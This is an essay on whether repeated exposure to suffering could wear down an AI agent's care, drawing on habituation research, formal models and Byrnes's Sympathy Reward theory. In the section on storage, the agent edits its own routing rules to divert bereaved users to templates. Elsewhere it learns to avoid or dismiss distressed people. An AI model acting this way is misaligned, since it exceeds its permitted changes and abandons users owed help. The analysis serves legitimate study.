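# Continual learning, frozen weights and memory resets: when can repeated exposure to suffering wear down an AI's care?

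## What care habituation is and where an agent can store it

Care habituation is a lasting decline in care caused by repeated exposure to suffering. The term is not standard in psychology or AI research, but the pattern is familiar from hospitals and crisis lines, where people who face suffering every day sometimes respond to it less over time. Whether an AI agent could change in the same way depends largely on what it keeps from one encounter to the next.

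Suppose an AI agent answers messages for a support service. One night a man writes that his wife has died, he hasn't slept for three days and he doesn't know whom to call. The agent asks whether he is safe, finds a bereavement line that is open and offers to stay in the chat while he rings. Months later, someone else sends the same message, word for word. It is the thousandth of its kind, and the agent replies with two sentences of condolence and a link.

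Length and warmth are poor measures of care, because a shorter reply can be the better one. After a thousand such conversations, the agent may care less than it did, but it may also have learned that people in this state read only two sentences and that a link is what gets them to phone.

Care here means a disposition to notice another's suffering and act to relieve it. Psychologists' definitions often include more. *Compassion fatigue in helping professions* (Mohd Noor, Suryana and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of compassion with five elements: recognising suffering, understanding it as part of human life, feeling empathy, tolerating the discomfort that empathy brings, and being moved to act. Nobody has a good way to check the felt elements in a machine, so the test of care for AI systems here is behaviour, with no claim about feeling.

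### Four things that could have happened to the reply

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus, where the decline isn't caused by tired senses or muscles. If the agent had only habituated, its replies to this kind of message would have weakened gradually, and some of the old response would have returned after a month without such messages. To count as care habituation, the decline must last and must affect what the agent does for the man, not only how it talks to him.

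Learned avoidance is a habit of not attending to suffering. An agent with this habit might skim the message, or pass it to another queue after the first line. If it had to read the whole message, its reply could be as good as it was at first, because it still reacts to the suffering it attends to. People do something similar. *To empathize with a group or an individual?* (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, 2025) builds on an "empathy selection task", in which participants choose whether to empathise, and on earlier findings that people often decline when empathy seems burdensome. *Empathy at the Gates* describes the dispute behind this task. Some researchers treat empathy as a limited resource that runs out with use, while others treat it as a choice people make by weighing its benefits and burdens. Rest should help if empathy is a limited resource, but if it is a choice, better incentives could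 bring it back without any rest.

Compassion fatigue is the exhaustion and reduced concern reported by people who care for those who are suffering. It is broader than habituation or avoidance. Mohd Noor and colleagues write that Joinson brought the term into health care in 1992 to describe emergency nurses who had lost the ability to nurture, and that Figley later described the condition as a cost of caring. Reported symptoms include intrusive thoughts about clients' traumas, poor sleep, loss of energy and reluctance to hear clients' stories. This reluctance is avoidance, so the categories overlap, and some researchers find the term too vague to be useful.

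*Kindergarten teachers' compassion fatigue* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects conflicting definitions of the condition, some based on losing the ability to empathise and others on losing the motivation. Its survey of 1,161 teachers in Zhejiang, China, linked fatigue to both, but weakly, with correlations of −0.18 for ability and −0.17 for motivation. Together, the two explained under 4% of the differences in fatigue between teachers beyond what age, job title and similar factors explained. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it also cannot show whether the fatigue or the loss of empathy came first. If an AI agent wrote that it was exhausted, that would be even less conclusive. In the support-service case, "compassion fatigue" would at most describe a general decline, with worse replies to the bereaved, worse work elsewhere and perhaps some text about being worn out.

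### How researchers recognise habituation

A cat turns its head when a bell rings. After many rings, it turns less often and less far. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn to the bell again the next time it rings. The decline is not due to deafness or a tired neck. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* explains that recordings from the first relay of the brain's hearing pathway still show a response to the bell, and that a different stimulus can still draw a head turn of the same size.

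Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation in 1966, and researchers who work on many species met in August 2007 to revise the list. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin and colleagues, 2009) changed only a few entries substantially and added a tenth, on long-term habituation. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes the revised list in full. Several entries give tests that one could run on the support agent.

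One characteristic is recovery after a pause, in which the response returns at least in part once the stimulus is withheld. Another is dishabituation, in which a different stimulus restores the response to the original one, as the mouse did for the bell. The agent's counterpart would be a sudden emergency of another sort, after which the next bereaved caller gets the full reply again. The response should also stay stronger for a stimulus unlike the repeated one. The 1966 list, as given in Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, emphasizes that habituation spreads to other stimuli, while the 2009 list emphasizes that it is partly specific. Both can be true at once. The extent of the spread is important for care because an agent that has gone flat on grief in general is failing at its job, whereas one that has gone flat on a single stock phrase is a nuisance.

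Responses to weak stimuli habituate faster, and responses to very strong ones may show no visible decline, so an agent's response to mild complaints should weaken well before its response to a message about a death. Frequent repetition and repeated rounds of exposure and recovery also speed the decline.

Most habituation fades with rest, but an agent that was back to normal every morning would not show care habituation. Care habituation most closely matches the entry that Rankin and colleagues added to the list, which covers effects of repetition that last for hours, days or weeks.

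Much of the evidence behind these lists comes from reflexes, such as a rat's startle, and care is not a reflex. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies the same characteristics to motivation, in the form of how hard an animal will work for a reward. If the animal habituates to the reward, its effort should decline within a session, and decline faster in the fifth daily session than in the first. Effort should also drop more when the reward is available every 10 seconds than every 100. These predictions concern rewards such as food. Extending them to another's suffering is an analogy, but it can guide what to measure.

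### Where an agent can store a change

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Its context is the text it uses to produce the next word, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that unless someone intervenes inside the model, a reply depends only on the weights, the context and a random draw among the options these leave open. So if the thousandth reply differs from the first by more than chance, the weights or the context must have changed.

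A working agent has more parts than a model, and a change can start in any of them. Developers, or the agent itself, can update:

- the weights;
- the context, which grows during a session;
- persistent memory, meaning notes or records outside the weights that go back into the context in later sessions;
- the surrounding program, which decides when to call the model and what to show it;
- the tools, such as a search function or a script for closing cases.

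Learned avoidance can also be stored in the surrounding program, where it is easy to overlook. If the support agent can edit its own routing rules, it might add one that sends every message containing the word "widow" to a template. The agent would then have learned to avoid widows, but the model's own reaction to them would be unchanged, and the weights and notes would show no sign of the avoidance.

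Agents that learn by reinforcement, meaning by trial and reward, also have separate reward and value functions. The reward function, fixed by evolution or a designer, scores what happens as good or bad. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of future reward, and it guides the agent's choices. Within-lifetime learning, the learning that one agent does from its own experience, changes only the value function. An agent could therefore learn to stay where it will not see others in pain, even though its reward function still scores their pain as badly as before. This possibility is central to the theory of Sympathy Reward, which traces care to a built-in reward. Rewards shape a language model during training, but once training stops and people use the model, its replies earn no reward that could change it.

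### Three kinds of agent

A brain-like agent is a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain is thought to, by reinforcement learning that never stops, so its weights change with every shift it works. A language-model agent with persistent memory has frozen weights, which do not change while the system is in use, but it writes notes and reads them in its next session. A language model with frozen weights and a context reset keeps no notes and starts each session with none of the earlier conversation in its context.

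The brain-like agent and the note-keeping agent are both capable of continual learning, meaning that experience during use can have lasting effects on them. The brain-like agent stores these changes in its weights, while the note-keeping agent stores them only as text.

What survives the end of a session:

| Store | Brain-like agent | Language-model agent with persistent memory | Language model with context reset |
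|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, with the session's changes | Yes, unchanged | Yes, unchanged |
| Context or passing activity | Fades | No | No |
| Stored notes | Not needed for learning | Yes, with the session's additions | None exist |
| Reward function | Yes, unchanged | Not active during use | Not active during use |
| Program and tools | Yes, with any edits | Yes, with any edits | Yes, as the operator left them |

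If each message opens a new session, a language model whose context resets between sessions processes the thousandth message as if it were the first. The two-sentence reply in the example could then occur only by chance or because the operator changed something between messages, unless many of the messages had come in a single long session.

For the other agents, which stores can hold a lasting decline in care, and which of those does a reset clear?

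There is already some evidence that an agent's weights can store a large drop in expressed care. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with a model whose earlier training had instilled compassion towards animals. The model scored 60.2% on 30 English-language test items. Further training on general helpfulness examples cut the score to 35.7%, so ordinary training can cause such a drop. After further training on coding examples instead, the score was 65.2%, not a significant change. But the helpfulness examples were not a long run of suffering, so the experiments don't show whether repeated exposure to suffering would also reduce care.

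Whether a decline counts as lasting also depends on what a reset clears. Schulz and Scheuber divide changed states into in-context ones, which vanish in a fresh conversation, and lasting ones, which survive because they are stored in the weights. Their fresh start leaves out memory files, so on their scheme a decline stored in the agent's notes is not lasting. That rule is sensible for testing whether the model itself has changed, but it is less helpful to the widower, who gets the cold reply every time the agent reloads its notes. Here, a decline has to count as lasting if stored text keeps renewing it, although a person can read and delete the notes, unlike a change in the weights.

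Changes to weights are harder to undo, although an operator can restore an earlier copy. Schulz and Scheuber observe that further training may keep a store of past experience and replay it. If the operator restores the old weights but keeps that store, the agent could learn the same indifference again.

### When a change in wording is a change in motivation

An agent may write warmly without helping, or help despite a curt tone. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) found a similar gap between self-description and choices in 24 language models. On a questionnaire, the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on average, but they picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time in 17 scenarios that forced a choice between helping oneself and helping someone else. The scenarios were hypothetical and cast the model as an adviser to a friend, and the only behaviour measured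 was a choice between A and B. Even with these limits, the gap shows that self-description is not enough to measure care.

Effort is better evidence. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o, rate their motivation for various tasks and then do them, with language models grading the work. Higher ratings went with better work, at correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. When a short preface framed a task as meaningless, effort, quality and length all fell, although the weights stayed the same. So if the support agent puts less effort into the thousandth message, something has changed, but one discouraging sentence in the context could be enough to cause the drop. A context reset would remove that sentence unless the agent had copied it into its notes.

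Care is harder to fake when the agent has to give something up. A test could check whether the agent gives up time, or a better score on another task, to help the man, and whether it picks up his message when it could take another. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the choice between messages. It gave 20 models pairs of questions and made each model answer the one it picked. The models tended to pick questions with a distressed tone. This result provides a baseline, because an agent that turned away from distress after long exposure would be reversing a tendency that fresh models show. The study did not test whether exposure wears down care, because no model faced a long run of distressed messages.

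Two other results from the same experiments show how easily one could misread such a reversal. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, and people in trouble often ask such questions. The models were also more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative, and a thousand near-identical messages are tedious whatever they are about.

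A fair test would therefore compare copies of one agent, which can't be done with nurses. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing the exposed agent with an identical copy that never had the exposure, and with a control copy that went through the same history minus the one suspected feature. Here the control would answer a thousand equally repetitive messages about, say, lost parcels. All the copies then get the widower's message and are asked whether its writer is in distress. A copy that recognises the distress and still does less for him has kept the ability but lost some of the disposition. Even so, a language model might act like a burnt-out nurse because its training text contains many descriptions of them. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states, and none ruled out this kind of explanation. The widower would get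 the same poor reply either way, but if the model were imitating burnt-out nurses, findings about real nurses would be a much weaker guide to what it will do next.

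## Formal models: habituation needs a lasting state, not changing weights

A simple electronic circuit can habituate. Each voltage pulse leaves some charge on a capacitor, and the charge lowers the output from the next pulse. When the pulses stop, the charge leaks away and the output recovers. The components stay the same throughout. In *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) compare this circuit with flies, single cells and cultured neurons. They argue that habituating systems share a fading memory of recent stimulation, which reduces their output.

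If they are right, frozen weights do not rule out habituation in an AI agent. Exposure only has to leave a trace elsewhere in the agent, and that trace has to weaken the response.

### One leaky memory is enough

Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), in *Minimal motifs for habituating systems*, looked for the simplest system whose response declines under repetition and returns after a pause. A response that merely shrank with time would fail, because it would go on shrinking during the pause. The response has to depend on how much stimulation there has been lately. Their model therefore has one changing quantity, a memory x, and a fixed rule that turns it into a response:

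dx/dt = βu − αx

y = u / (1 + x²)

The stimulus is u and the response is y, while β sets how fast the stimulus fills the memory x and α sets how fast the memory leaks. When x is near zero, the stimulus passes through at full strength, and when x is large, little of the stimulus gets through. Other damping rules work too. One of their runs has five pulses followed by ten empty periods. With their settings, the equations give a fifth response that is 29% of the first and a response after the pause that is 67% of the first.

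Throughout, α, β and the damping rule stay the same. They correspond to a language model's frozen weights, and x corresponds to whatever builds up in its context or notes. This analogy is structural, and it doesn't show that a language model contains anything like x for suffering.

The model does need a nonlinear step to habituate. In a linear system, the responses to separate pulses add up. If the output can't fall below zero, the second peak is at least as high as the first, because the second pulse produces its full response on top of whatever remains from the first. Neural networks contain many nonlinear steps, so this requirement doesn't exclude any of the agents considered here.

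The memory could also be a weight. The robot in *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* (2000) uses an older model by Stanley, in which the strength y of a connection between neurons declines under a stimulus S:

τ dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

Here y₀ is the original strength, and τ and α set the speed of decline and recovery. If x is the lost strength, y₀ − y, the equation becomes τ dx/dt = S − αx, which is the leaky memory again. The simulated patch of cortex in *Familiarization* also responds less to a repeated pattern, because learning changes its connections. So an observer who sees only a declining response can't tell whether weights have changed. The observer can find out by clearing one store and checking whether the response comes back.

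### A slow memory behind a fast one

In *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024) simulated small networks of proteins inside a cell. Each protein switches between an inactive and an active form. The stimulus activates a response protein and a memory protein, and the memory protein switches the response off. A single unit of this kind readily habituated and recovered. Animals also habituate faster when stimuli come more often. The researchers found no settings at which a single unit did this, but two units connected in series did.

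In the two-unit network they report, the first memory decays more than 20 times as fast as the second. With a stimulus every 25 time units, the response levelled off after 25 stimuli and took 2,063 time units to recover. With a stimulus every 15 time units, it levelled off after 14 stimuli and took 1,549 time units to recover. Frequent stimuli keep the fast memory full, which stops much of the signal from reaching the slow one. The slow memory has therefore built up less by the time the stimuli end, so the response recovers sooner.

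The slow memory also keeps building up after the response has levelled off. When stimulation continued past that point, recovery took 1,902 time units instead of 1,549. When the network rested for half its recovery time and the stimuli resumed, its response levelled off after 10 stimuli instead of 14.

Tests of the support agent would have to allow for this. A hundred grieving messages in one night might flatten its replies faster than a hundred spread over months, but have a smaller lasting effect. Rats startled by sounds show a similar pattern. Eckert and colleagues describe experiments in which all the rats took the same test after a rest, and those that had heard the sounds at longer intervals responded less.

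The combination of fast and slow memory also describes a nonliving material. *Electromagnetic Radiation Stimulated Learning in Perovskite Nickelates* models how ultraviolet light changes the electrical resistance of a nickel compound, using one variable for recent exposure and another for total exposure.

### Habituation as filtering

These models show how a response can decline. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, offers a reason why it should. A creature that contracts or hides at every touch can't feed, so it should respond only to real threats. In Gershman's model, the creature estimates the level of threat from noisy signals, and its response is the probability that the true level exceeds a danger threshold:

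response = Φ((x̂ − ψ) / σ)

Here x̂ is the estimate, σ the uncertainty about it and ψ the threshold. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. If the threshold is 0.5, the estimate 0.3 and the uncertainty 1, the response is 42%. Many similar signals might reduce the uncertainty to 0.2, which would lower the response to 16% even though the estimate hasn't changed. If the estimate were 0.7, the same drop in uncertainty would raise the response from 58% to 84%. Gershman's model therefore predicts habituation to signals below the threshold and sensitisation, a growing response, to signals above it.

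To apply this to care, we can replace danger with need. The support agent would then do less for the widower because earlier messages had made it confident that such messages rarely need more. The threshold ψ would not have changed, and a message that signalled greater need could still get a full response. The agent's belief about how much help people need would have changed, but its disposition to help could be intact. That belief might be wrong, for example if people stop writing after a curt reply and the agent takes their silence as evidence that nothing was the matter.

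The parameters also stay fixed during each of Gershman's simulations. Only the history of signals builds up, and the model keeps all of it, much as a language model's context keeps the conversation. When Gershman made the timescale so short that earlier signals carried no information about the present, habituation disappeared.

Some damping can be useful. The model in *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* has a receptor and a storage mechanism that feeds back to suppress the response. Information gain about the surroundings was highest at intermediate levels of habituation. Gaining information about a signal is different from helping the person who sent it, but an operator who erased every trace of earlier conversations might lose something worth keeping.

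The models cover different parts of the list of ten characteristics:

| Characteristic | Smart and colleagues | Eckert and colleagues | Gershman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline with repetition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery after a pause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger decline in later rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faster decline under frequent stimuli | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faster recovery after frequent stimuli | With a second memory | Yes | Yes |
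| Less decline for strong stimuli | With a filter on the input | Yes | Yes |
| Build-up after the response levels off | With a threshold on the output | Yes | Yes |
| Partly specific to the stimulus | Not modelled | Not modelled | Yes |
| Dishabituation by another stimulus | With a second input that empties the memory | Not modelled | Yes |
| Weaker dishabituation when repeated | Not modelled | Not modelled | Yes |
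| Effects lasting hours, days or weeks | Not modelled | In part | Not modelled |

The models are weakest on long-term habituation, the last row, which matters most for care habituation. Eckert and colleagues count their network as showing it only because the network habituates faster the second time, if the new stimuli come before it has fully recovered. They add that their models offer little insight into memories that last for days, which in animals may depend on making new proteins.

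### A worked example with two stores

The following example is illustrative. Its numbers are invented to show how stores and resets interact. Let the agent's response to a suffering person be

R = (1 − f)(1 − w)

where f is a fast store, such as the context, and w is a slow store, such as the weights. Both start at 0, which makes R equal to 1, a full response. Each exposure closes 10% of the gap between f and 1, and 0.1% of the gap between w and 1. A session has 20 exposures.

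Suppose first that w is fixed at zero. After 20 exposures, R is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If the operator clears f between sessions, R returns to 1 at the start of each session, however many came before.

If a memory carries 30% of f from each session into the next, the response starts the second session at 0.74 and every later session near 0.73. It can't start much lower, because f never exceeds 1 and so the memory never carries over more than 0.3. Deleting the memory restores the response to 1.

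If w also learns and the operator clears only f, the response starts the second session at 0.98. Few tests would detect a 2% loss, especially alongside a drop to 0.12 that disappears when f is cleared. But the losses compound, and after 50 sessions and 1,000 exposures, the opening response is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37.

| Set-up | Opening response after 50 sessions | After 20 more exposures |
|---|---|---|
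| w fixed, f cleared | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| w fixed, 30% of f carried over | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| w learns, f cleared | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| w learns, 30% of f carried over | 0.27 | 0.03 |

With both kinds of change at work, deleting the memory would lift the opening response from 0.27 to 0.37 and no higher.

As written, w never fades, so rest doesn't restore the response. Strictly speaking, a decline that never reverses is not habituation. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* treats reversibility as the condition that separates habituation from fatigue. If w instead lost 2% of its value between sessions, the opening response would level off near 0.51, where each night's recovery would cancel the day's loss.

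The example also lets every exposure reach w at full strength. In the two-unit models, the fast memory weakens each exposure before it reaches the slow one. If w responded only to the share of each exposure that f let through, the opening response after 50 sessions would be about 0.64 instead of 0.37. But if the operator then cleared f after every message, w would again receive each exposure at full strength, and the figure would return to 0.37. So in an agent built like this, clearing the context more often would speed up the lasting change. It is unknown whether any real agent is built like this. Smart and colleagues describe the transfer from fading to durable storage as an open problem for both biological and computational systems.

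### When a reset works

A reset removes only the changes stored in what it clears. It restores the original response only if it clears every store that has come to dampen that response and nothing refills those stores afterwards.

For a language model with frozen weights and no notes, a context reset meets this condition between sessions, but R can still fall to 0.12 within a session. If the model has persistent memory, the operator must also delete the notes that cause the damping. In a brain-like agent, restoring earlier weights would also erase anything else the agent had learned since then.

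A reset can also undo habituation that rest does not. Most language models are transformers, in which any part of the context can influence the next word. Smart and colleagues point out that this influence does not fade with distance. If the damping came from the context, a month's pause in a conversation would change nothing, because the model would resume with the same text. Some newer designs add components whose memory does fade, and a system with a limited context eventually has to drop some of its text. Otherwise f stays where it is until somebody clears it. Nickel oxide can behave in a similar way. Its response to repeated pulses of hydrogen declines, and in the experiments that Smart and colleagues describe, withholding the hydrogen did not restore the response, but a pulse of ozone did.

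A new copy may also start out habituated. Slime moulds, which have no neurons, learn over five days to cross a bridge laced with bitter quinine. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that this habituation survives when the slime mould fuses with a genetically identical one. In *Stentor*, a large single-celled organism, the habituated state can outlast cell division. An operator who started a new support agent by copying a running one, along with its notes, would also copy its f.

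### What the models leave out

Repeated exposure can also strengthen a response, whereas the response in the worked example can only shrink. Eckert and colleagues had to filter out growing responses when they searched for habituating ones, and *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes simple genetic circuits for habituation and for sensitisation. A support agent whose notes recorded how badly things had gone for earlier callers might do more for the next one.

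The example also assumes that the agent attends to every message. If it learned to avoid messages from the bereaved, R could stay near 1 while they got no help.

R also doesn't represent the agent's goals. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* models habituation to stress as a possible change in those goals, so that a habituated agent aims for different states than before. A support agent whose goals had changed this way might still answer quickly and at length while aiming to close the case.

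The largest open question is whether real systems have such stores for care. The best evidence for a leaky memory comes from much simpler behaviour. Smart and colleagues describe work by Boon and colleagues, who recorded whether flies jumped when the lights went out. They fitted a three-parameter version of the model to 1,050 responses from each of more than a hundred flies. The differences between individual flies were stable for weeks. Smart and colleagues caution that even in this case, a good fit does not show that x corresponds to anything in particular inside the fly.

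Care involves more steps than a jump. The support agent has to notice that the man is in distress, work out what he needs and find a bereavement line that is open. Exposure could weaken one of these steps without affecting the others, and a single number for R wouldn't show which. Researchers could also compare three copies of an exposed agent to help find where the effect of exposure is stored, clearing one copy's context, deleting another's notes and restoring the third's old weights. The copies' replies to the widower's message would show which change restored which step.

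## A theory of care in brain-like agents

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of how the human brain produces care. He developed it to find out whether similar machinery could make a future AI care about people. The theory splits care into parts, and repeated exposure to suffering could affect each part differently. It is unproven, and nobody has found the brain circuit it describes or built a brain-like agent.

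In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes is sure of the general ingredients, such as innate detectors for faces and voices, but calls his specific circuit for compassion speculative and oversimplified at best. The circuit would also be hard to test. When a reader commenting on *Social drives 1* (2025) proposed measuring people's facial muscles, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result. So the theory is weak evidence about how people work, but it is more useful as a design, because whoever built an agent this way would know which parts it had.

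### A fixed reward and learned desires

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the steering part as "mostly hardwired". This part contains the reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. The learning part builds a model of the world and, separately, a value function.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that an agent's model of the world and its value function both keep learning throughout life. A support agent that finds out the bereavement line closes at midnight updates its model of the world but still wants the same things. If several calls go badly and it comes to dread the night shift, its value function has changed.

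A desire, in his sense, is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so came to seem good in itself. It lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. For example, someone who tries a new activity and finds it completely miserable may try it once more, but probably not ten more times.

By this rule, an agent would soon lose any care it had picked up by accident. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy arises by default. A brain represents its own comfort and another's comfort in similar ways, so some of its liking for its own spills over to the other's. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the spillover can't last. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta, which looks similar, but learns from the first bite whether it does. In the same way, a baby who loves hugs may briefly enjoy seeing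 someone else hugged, until its brain learns that the sight brings no hug.

A reader objected that in a very social species, whose young can rarely look after themselves, the well-being of others often predicts one's own, so learning might preserve some empathy. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits as soon as their circumstances change, and that adolescents are notorious for not caring about their parents' well-being even while still depending on them. The reader then argued that being nice to people benefits a person in almost all environments, not only in childhood, so people keep correctly predicting that it will. If Byrnes is right, care lasts only if other people's suffering or recovery keeps triggering a reward signal.

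### How another's distress becomes a negative reward

Byrnes calls this reward Sympathy Reward. Suppose the support agent is brain-like and takes the widower's call by video. On Byrnes's account, the following happens:

1. Innate detectors respond to the man's face and voice and switch on a signal that the agent is thinking of a person.
2. This signal directs the agent's attention to him and, for a fraction of a second, away from its own state.
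3. Any idea of a feeling that is active at that moment therefore concerns him. A predictor that learned from the agent's own pleasure and displeasure responds to the idea, in this case with displeasure.
4. The steering part receives the displeasure together with the person signal. If the agent regards the man as a friend, the steering part issues a negative reward.
5. Arousal, a state of alertness that jumps when an encounter seems important, scales the reward up or down.

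For an AI, words such as "displeasure" refer to signals in the design and imply nothing about feeling. Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams, but a rough formula for it would be:

reward = P × F × A × E

P is 1 when the person signal is on and 0 when it is off. F runs from +1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy. A is arousal, and E is how the other person seems to feel, with negative values for distress. If P, F and A are 1 and E is −1, the reward is −1, a punishment. If the person's distress lifts and E returns to 0, the punishment stops.

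The same circuit produces Approval Reward when the other person is thinking about the agent, for example when the man thanks it. If F is negative, the signs flip and an enemy's suffering becomes rewarding.

### Why compassion extends to absent people

A person can care about a friend in another country, whom no innate detector can pick up. Byrnes explains how this is possible using the simpler case of a spider. Evolution could build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that someone only knows is nearby. If the value function alone generalised from seen spiders to unseen ones, it would soon learn that unseen spiders bring no punishment, and people could feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes therefore argues that the reward machinery must contain a learned predictor, which responds to the thought of a spider and triggers real reward signals.

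The person signal also has a learned predictor, which detects people. It updates when a face or voice sets off the innate detectors. It still responds to thoughts of people when nobody is present, but its learning rate is then zero, so it never learns to ignore people who are absent.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines being offered a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens, too far away for anyone ever to find out, and give his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse to press it because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI whose reward depended only on outward events would get no punishment for accepting such deals, so it would learn to accept them.

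Byrnes at first attributed much of this difference to the paused learning, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that he overstated its role. By itself, pausing leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. Kindness comes from a reward function that responds to the belief that others are happy or suffering. Pausing can preserve but not create compassion for absent people.

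If the support agent's detector worked like a human one, typed messages would not affect it, because they contain no face or voice. Video calls would update it, but each call would confirm that a face and a voice mean a person. Repeated messages or calls would therefore not teach the detector to stop recognising people. A designer would have to decide what counts as presence, and Byrnes suggests using ordinary machine-learning classifiers for faces and speech.

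### Five ways sympathy fails, and the motive to look away

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways in which someone can suffer without setting off Sympathy Reward. Each has a counterpart in the formula and in the support service:

| Why sympathy doesn't fire | In the formula | In the support service |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isn't thinking about the person | No input | It passes the message on after one line |
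| It doesn't think of them as a person | P is 0 | It sees a ticket to close |
| It sees them as an enemy | F is negative | It takes the man for someone abusing the service |
| It sees them as unimportant | A is small | It ranks him as a routine case |
| It thinks they are doing well | E is wrong | It takes his silence for recovery |

Any of these can be an innocent mistake, but Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward also motivates them. Another person's distress is unpleasant, and helping can end the unpleasantness, but so can any of the five failures. The simplest is to look away and think about something else. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he writes that sharing someone's bad feeling can motivate a person to help or to shut the sufferer out, "as can happen in compassion fatigue".

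So a brain-like agent could neglect people because their suffering still affects it. This learned avoidance could occur without any habituation. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend.

Looking away can also distort what the agent believes. Byrnes explains in *Valence & Beliefs* that people can influence their beliefs by choosing where to look, although they can't believe whatever they want. Someone who wants their wallet to be full can't keep believing it is once they look inside and see it's empty. A support agent that opened fewer messages from bereaved people would see less of their distress, and might sincerely conclude that most of them were fine.

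### What repeated exposure can change

Innate reward is the part that should change least. Byrnes treats it as fixed for life, with some exceptions. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* mentions that a hardwired circuit can have a single adjustable setting that changes semi-permanently under specific conditions. The theory doesn't require the circuit for Sympathy Reward to have such a setting, but if it did, exposure to suffering might permanently weaken the reward. An AI might also be able to rewrite its own reward function, which people cannot do.

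The value function can change with every encounter, so it is the part most open to wear.

Attention is partly voluntary, and the value function controls the voluntary part. If the agent learns that attending to suffering is unpleasant, it will tend to attend to it less. Involuntary attention, like the attention drawn by an itch that is impossible to ignore, bypasses the value function, so the agent can't learn from reward to switch it off. But ordinary habituation might still weaken it, because attention caught by a face is an orienting reflex, like the head turn of the cat that stopped responding to the bell.

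Learning can also change arousal. Byrnes gives the example of Zoe, a tyrannical boss, whose employee learns to tense up whenever she might be coming over to talk. By the same mechanism, an agent could learn from a thousand uneventful calls that calls from the bereaved are routine, which would lower its arousal and therefore its Sympathy Reward. Of all the changes the theory allows, this comes closest to care habituation, because it requires repetition but no failure to help.

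However, arousal doesn't always fade. Predicting that something is alarming can itself cause arousal, which then seems to confirm the prediction. Byrnes notes that a fear of harmless spiders can therefore persist through thousands of encounters.

Lower arousal may sometimes help the person in distress. In a comment under *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes compares another person's distress to litter in a park. Someone might pick up a single piece, but would probably walk away from a dumpster's worth of smelly trash. He suggests that the more overwhelming the bad feeling, the more appealing it is to shut the other person out. A somewhat calmer agent might keep paying attention to that person for longer.

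A shift in the friend-or-enemy setting could damage the agent's care the most. Byrnes suggests that when thoughts of someone coincide with bad feelings, the setting probably shifts a little towards enemy. Sympathy Reward makes thoughts of a suffering person unpleasant, so a caller who never got better could gradually come to seem like an enemy, and the agent would then find their pain rewarding.

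Byrnes proposes keeping an AI's setting permanently on the friend side. His one reservation is that an agent without spite might be worse at recognising it in others, because the circuit recognises other people's emotions through the agent's own.

### When attending no longer pays

The following numbers are invented to show how the value function could teach an agent to look away. Attending to a sufferer costs the agent 1, and relieving the suffering is worth 3. The agent's reward is therefore +2 if its help works and −1 if it doesn't. Looking away brings 0. If p is the chance that help works, the expected reward for attending is

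−1 + 3p

which is positive only when p is above one third. The agent keeps an estimate V of what attending is worth, and after each encounter it moves V a tenth of the way towards the reward r that it actually received:

new V = V + 0.1 × (r − V)

Suppose the agent learned its job at a service where help worked half the time. At p = 0.5, attending is worth +0.5 on average, and V has settled there. The agent then moves to a service where help works only one time in five. Attending is now worth −0.4 on average, and after n encounters the expected estimate is

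V = −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ

The average V is +0.03 after seven updates and −0.01 after eight. Once V is below zero, looking away seems better. Some agents would give up sooner than average. Four failures in a row are enough to take V from +0.5 to below zero, and 41% of agents would start at the new service with four failures.

If conditions later improve and help works half the time again, the agent won't find out, because it learns the value of attending only when it attends. It will keep looking away unless it explores, which means occasionally trying an option that looks worse.

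Erasing the agent's memories of the failed calls would not help if V is stored in the weights. An operator could instead restore earlier weights or make the agent attend again. If V is −0.01, a single success would raise it to +0.19.

The agent reacts to suffering the same way throughout, since distress subtracts 1 on the last call just as on the first. Its estimate changes because it fails to help, not because of the number of exposures. If p had stayed at 0.5, an agent that kept attending would have had an expected estimate of +0.5 after ten calls or ten thousand.

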